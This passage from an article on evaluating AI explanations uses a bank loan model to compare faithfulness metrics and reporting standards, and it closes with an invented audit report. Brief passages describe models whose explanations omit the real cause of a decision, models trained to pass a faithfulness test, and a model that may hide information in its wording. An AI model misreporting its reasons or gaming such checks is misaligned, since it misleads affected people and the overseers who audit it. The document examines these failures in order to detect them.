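The second faithfulness metric was similar to one part of the first, as both involve rewriting an explanation to support another answer and checking whether the model switches. But the two metrics disagreed about as often on the other five sets of questions as on ECQA, and neither was always more lenient. On school maths problems, an average of 119 explanations per model passed only the LExT test and 10 passed only the other. On questions about what caused an event, 32 passed only the LExT test and 70 passed only the other.

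Choosing the most faithful explanations for the prompt raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average, whichever metric the researchers used. But in some cases the choice of metric mattered a great deal. For Mistral 7B on the maths problems, accuracy fell by 5.7 points with LExT and by 40.5 points with the other metric. Unfaithful explanations could also be useful, since choosing those that did worst on the second metric raised accuracy on questions about sarcasm by 10.9 points.

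The worked examples were questions the model had got wrong, and the researchers had it explain the correct answer instead of its own. The model had never reached that answer by itself, so it's unclear what a faithful explanation of it would be. The scores probably measure whether an explanation supports an answer more than whether it identifies what caused the answer.

### What a merged score hides

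Suppose the bank has two explanations of the same refusal. Explanation A gives the debts as the reason. It is convincing and stable, but it leaves out the postcode, which affected the decision. Explanation B includes the postcode, but it convinces fewer people and varies more from run to run.

| | Plausibility | Faithfulness | Robustness | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
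| Explanation A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Explanation B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The harmonic mean of three scores is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so for A it is 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.2 + 1/0.9) = 0.42. A has the higher ordinary mean because its two high scores make up for the low one. B has the higher harmonic mean because A's low faithfulness score pulls A's harmonic mean down sharply. Both formulas are valid, but choosing between them means deciding whether an explanation's convincing style can make up for omitting a cause.

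The harmonic mean is also sensitive to how researchers measured the lowest score. If a more lenient faithfulness test gave A 0.35 instead of 0.2 and left B at 0.8, A's harmonic mean would rise to 0.59 and exceed B's. Scorers can easily differ by that much, as the hint test showed.

The harmonic mean also doesn't show which property is low. An explanation that scored 0.2 for plausibility and 0.9 for both faithfulness and robustness would get the same 0.42. It might be a blunt statement that the bank's model refuses people from that postcode. The auditor would want to read that explanation most, but the merged score wouldn't distinguish it from the one that left the postcode out.

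## What would a common standard for evaluating explanations need?

A common standard could specify which test everyone must use, or only what everyone must report about the test they chose. Most proposals so far are about reporting. Even a reporting standard would change current practice a lot, since chain-of-thought studies often give a single faithfulness rate from a single scorer.

### What to report

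A study should first state what claim its score supports and who will use it. "The model's explanations are faithful" is too broad to test. The bank could use a few hundred forms to test a narrower claim, that the explanation of a refusal gives the postcode as a reason whenever a new postcode would turn the refusal into an approval. If a study doesn't state its claim, readers may assume that a result about one influence applies to all of them.

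The study should also name the test it used, not only the property it measured. A faithfulness score of 80% could mean that 80% of explanations acknowledged a hint, or that 80% of answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) examined eleven surveys of explainable AI and found that researchers often introduced a metric without saying which property it measured, and that different papers used the same name for different calculations.

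If a person or program has to interpret the explanation, the study should publish the rules for doing so. For an LLM judge, that means the full prompt. Otherwise readers can't tell whether merely mentioning a hint counted as acknowledging its influence.

Young recommends publishing the rules, applying at least two scorers to the same data, reporting the range of results, and being cautious about comparing papers that used different scorers. Ordinary error bars don't show disagreement between scorers. Young's 95% intervals were 81.9% to 83.3% for one scorer and 68.8% to 70.6% for another, so a reader who saw only one interval would think they knew the rate to within about a point. Cost rarely justifies using only one scorer, since the more expensive of these two cost $48.99 for 10,276 cases, or about half a cent each.

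A range can also be misleading if its two ends measure different things, as Young's did. Publishing both figures and explaining what each measures would be clearer.

### How to check the test

Any study that changes the question or the reasoning should report how strong the changes were. Otherwise, a model may look unfaithful because it ignored an error too small to matter, such as debts of £9,100 instead of £9,000.

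Repeated runs prevent researchers from mistaking random variation for an effect, but a small number of runs still leaves much uncertainty. If the bank resubmits an unchanged form 10 times and gets 10 refusals, the true chance of approval could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% limit). After 50 refusals out of 50, the limit is about 6%.

A baseline shows what happens when experimenters change nothing or give no explanation, and a control shows what happens when they make a change that should be irrelevant. The unlearning test needed a control because much of its score came from side effects. Hint tests would benefit from one too. Suppose the loan model cites a colleague's note in 90% of the cases where the note changed its decision, but also in 90% of the cases where it didn't. Its acknowledgement rate is 90%, but the citation doesn't help a reader tell whether the note mattered.

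Researchers should also test the metric on explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. The unfaithful ones should have the fault under study, because a metric that detects a false reason may still miss an omitted one. Young suggests that people label a sample of the texts. These labels could settle whether a text acknowledges a hint, but not whether the model relied on it.

Finally, a report should give separate scores for faithfulness, plausibility and robustness, so that a convincing style can't make up for an omission. It should also describe the raters who judged plausibility, as Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend.

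### Cards, categories and toolkits

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that every paper introducing a metric include a standard card with 12 fields. These cover the property the metric measures, its assumptions, the evidence that it works, its known failures and how it relates to other metrics. One field, "gaming risk", describes how an explanation could score well without being any better.

Their worked example is a deletion test for highlights, similar to comprehensiveness. A method could game the test by highlighting features whose removal makes the input look bizarre, so that the model's confidence falls for the wrong reason. The test is also known to fail when the model can use another feature that carries the same information. If the loan form gave both monthly and annual income, for example, deleting one might change nothing even though income was decisive.

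The card describes a metric but doesn't report the results of using it, so the bank would need more information. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a card that describes the explanation method in one section and gives its scores in another. The intended readers include users and regulators.

Other proposals help researchers choose or run a test. The VXAI framework by Dembinsky and colleagues sorts metrics by the quality they measure, the type of explanation and the context the evaluation requires. This would help someone find a suitable metric, but as Gipiškis and Kurasova point out, the framework doesn't specify what to report. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarises a 2025 seminar where participants worked on reusable experiment designs.

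*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) offers ready-made code that runs eight methods for scoring the words of a text, then measures the faithfulness, plausibility and complexity of the results. On a collection of film reviews, a different method did best on each property, which a merged score would have hidden. Using the same code and data removes many accidental differences between studies.

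However, the toolkit doesn't evaluate prose explanations or measure robustness. It uses a language model only to put the word scores into sentences for non-experts. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that such rewriting can omit causes or invent them, so a good faithfulness score for the highlighted words doesn't show that the prose is faithful. They suggest restricting what the model can write and adding a step to verify it.

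### Actionability

Herrewijnen and colleagues also want researchers to evaluate actionability, which is whether an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and act on them. One suggestion is to compare people who receive an explanation with people who receive none or a basic one. Researchers would measure how accurate the participants' decisions are, how long they take and how often participants wrongly overrule the model.

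The bank could run a similar experiment with refused applicants, who would each change one thing on the form and apply again. If 30 out of 100 succeeded after reading the explanation, compared with 22 out of 100 who saw only the refusal, the explanation would have raised the success rate by 8 percentage points.

The result depends on who is acting on the explanation. An accurate statement that the postcode caused the refusal is of little use to an applicant who can't move house, but very useful to a lawyer preparing a complaint. The explanation about debts might do better in the experiment with applicants, because they can reduce their debts.

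Herrewijnen and colleagues describe models' explanations as questionably faithful but potentially highly actionable, yet they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. These claims are in some tension, but both can be true in different situations. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's records, whatever caused the model to write it. A loan applicant cannot check a claim about how the bank's model decides, so actionability can't replace faithfulness there. Herrewijnen and colleagues made their proposal in an opinion paper and have not tested it in an experiment.

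### Official standards and the law

Official documents set general aims for explanations but give little guidance on measuring them. Neither the US government's principles of explainable AI nor the explanation provision of the EU's AI Act specifies a metric or a minimum score for prose explanations.

The US principles come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, say that an explainable system should:

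- give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
- give explanations that the intended audience understands;
- give explanations that correctly reflect how it produced the output;
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough.

Any explanation, even a false one, satisfies the first principle. The second concerns understanding, which is not quite the same as plausibility. An applicant would understand "We refused the loan because of your first name" without finding it reasonable. The third is close to faithfulness, and NIST deliberately leaves the choice of metric open because different audiences need different amounts of detail. Robustness of explanations has no principle of its own, but Phillips and colleagues, in their review of existing metrics, list a test of how much an explanation changes under noise as a measure of accuracy.

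The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have also published a specification on explainability, TS 6254, which they describe as guidance (ISO/IEC, 2025). The free preview contains no metric or minimum score for prose explanations, but the paid full text includes a clause on evaluation.

In the March 2025 draft, ISO/IEC distinguish a "rationale", which identifies what affected a decision, from a "justification", which is sufficient to choose that decision but may have played no part in it. Under the draft's definition, an explanation can express either one. So if debts of £9,000 are enough to justify refusing the loan, the bank's sentence about debts is an explanation even if only the postcode affected the decision. A standard for faithfulness would have to require a rationale.

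The draft also uses "simulatability" to mean a person's ability to work through the information mentally and arrive at the system's output. Most researchers use the word for tests of something closer to what the draft calls "behavioural accuracy", a match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions. A bank that asked two suppliers for a simulatability score could therefore get two different measurements.

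Under *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as worded on the AI Act Service Desk in July 2026, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" when certain high-risk AI systems contribute to decisions that seriously affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The organisation that uses the system must provide it, so the bank couldn't just forward the model's own explanation if that left out the model's role. A postcode that changed the outcome would probably count as a main element, but the article gives no method for finding out whether it did.

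The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, an adviser to the EU's highest court gave the opinion that this information includes the reasons for a particular result.

BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, including credit decisions. That is close to a test of actionability. But BEUC is a consumer organisation, so this is its view of what the law should achieve, not a ruling on what the law requires.

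### Should there be one standard test?

One argument against a standard test is that people need explanations for different purposes. Suppose a standard required explanations to disclose 90% of the influences that changed a decision. That might be more than a film recommendation service needs, but it would still allow a lender to send 100 misleading letters for every 1,000 loan refusals that depended on the applicant's postcode.

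Another argument is that developers would train their models to pass. If the standard were a hint test with notes from colleagues, a developer could train the loan model to mention every note it saw. Its acknowledgement rate would rise to 100%, but its explanations would still leave out the postcode. Phillips and colleagues describe a precedent from research on older explanation tools. A system behaved differently on the slightly altered inputs that such tools use, which hid how it treated real cases.

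A single narrow metric also can't support general claims. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that chains of thought that failed to acknowledge a hint tended to be longer than those that did. This doesn't show that shorter reasoning is more faithful in general, because faithfulness could also concern whether a model hides information in its choice of words. A model trained to write briefly might conceivably become better at hiding information this way. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a hint test could not rule it out. Running every available test wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because some tests put models in unnatural situations that reveal little about ordinary use.

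These are good arguments against requiring one test for everything, but not against a standard for reporting. Gipiškis and Kurasova's card doesn't require any particular metric, and researchers can mark a field as not applicable if they explain why. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for AI evaluations in general, treats even a partly completed card as useful.

Flexible reporting still lets a developer choose the test on which its model does best. Even complete and honest reports may be impossible to compare if they use different tests. Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that their card doesn't settle whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another.

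A reasonable compromise would be to standardise reporting everywhere and require particular tests only for particular uses. For instance, a regulator could require lenders to test their models by changing facts on real loan applications, without telling them in advance which facts it would check. This would make it harder to train a model for the test, and the results would at least concern lending decisions.

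### A specimen report

The report below is invented, including all the figures. It shows what the bank might publish about the loan model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a new postcode would turn a refusal into an approval, the refusal letter gives the postcode as a reason |
| Intended use | Internal audit of refusal letters |
| Sample | 400 refusals, selected at random from one month; one post-hoc explanation per letter |
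| Test | Replace the postcode with one from the district with the most approvals and change nothing else. Run each version 20 times. The postcode counts as decisive if the approval rate rises by at least 50 percentage points |
| Baseline | The model approved unchanged forms in 2% of runs |
| Control | Adding extra spaces met the 50-point threshold for 1 form out of 400 |
| Decisive postcodes | 60 refusals out of 400 (15%) |
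| Faithfulness, keyword search | 9 of those 60 letters mention the postcode or area (15%) |
| Faithfulness, LLM judge | 6 of those 60 letters give the postcode as a reason (10%; 95% interval 5% to 20%) |
| Same scorers, other 340 letters | Keyword search: 34 (10%). LLM judge: 17 (5%) |
| Check of the stated reason | All 60 letters cite debts. Cutting the debts by 90% met the same threshold in 45 cases |
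| Known answers | 50 pairs of explanations from a copy of the model known to use both debts and postcode. The judge preferred the complete explanation in 46 pairs and tied on 4 (diagnosticity 0.96) |
| Plausibility | 60 past applicants gave an average rating of 4.1 out of 5. Letters swapped between applicants averaged 2.7 |
| Robustness | The main reason stayed the same in 94% of repeated runs and 91% of rewordings |
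| Gaming risk | A model that cited the postcode in every letter would score 100% |
| Not tested | Age, name, combinations of facts, approvals, later versions of the model |
| Scoring rules | Keyword list and full judge prompt in the appendix |

A reader could conclude that the postcode was decisive in about 15% of the sampled refusals and that the letters rarely mentioned it. The choice of scorer makes little difference to that conclusion. The debts cited in the letters were usually a real reason too, because cutting them would also have reversed most of these refusals.

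The report also shows that a mention of the postcode is a poor guide to its influence. According to the judge, 23 letters gave the postcode as a reason, but it was decisive in only 6 of those cases. It may have had a smaller effect in some of the other 17, since the threshold of 50 points is high.

The letters scored well on plausibility because applicants found them reasonable, and on robustness because the model gave the same reasons fairly consistently. The bank would not have learned of the omission from either score.

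The 10% figure covers only one influence in 60 letters, so it would be wrong to call the model's explanations "10% faithful". The other 340 letters could omit the applicant's age or name. The known-answer check mainly shows that the judge can recognise a missing postcode, not that the 50-point threshold is right. Lawyers would have to decide whether the postcode was a principal reason in the legal sense. The bank could use the report to choose between this model and a competitor's only if someone ran the same test on both, with the same forms and scorers.
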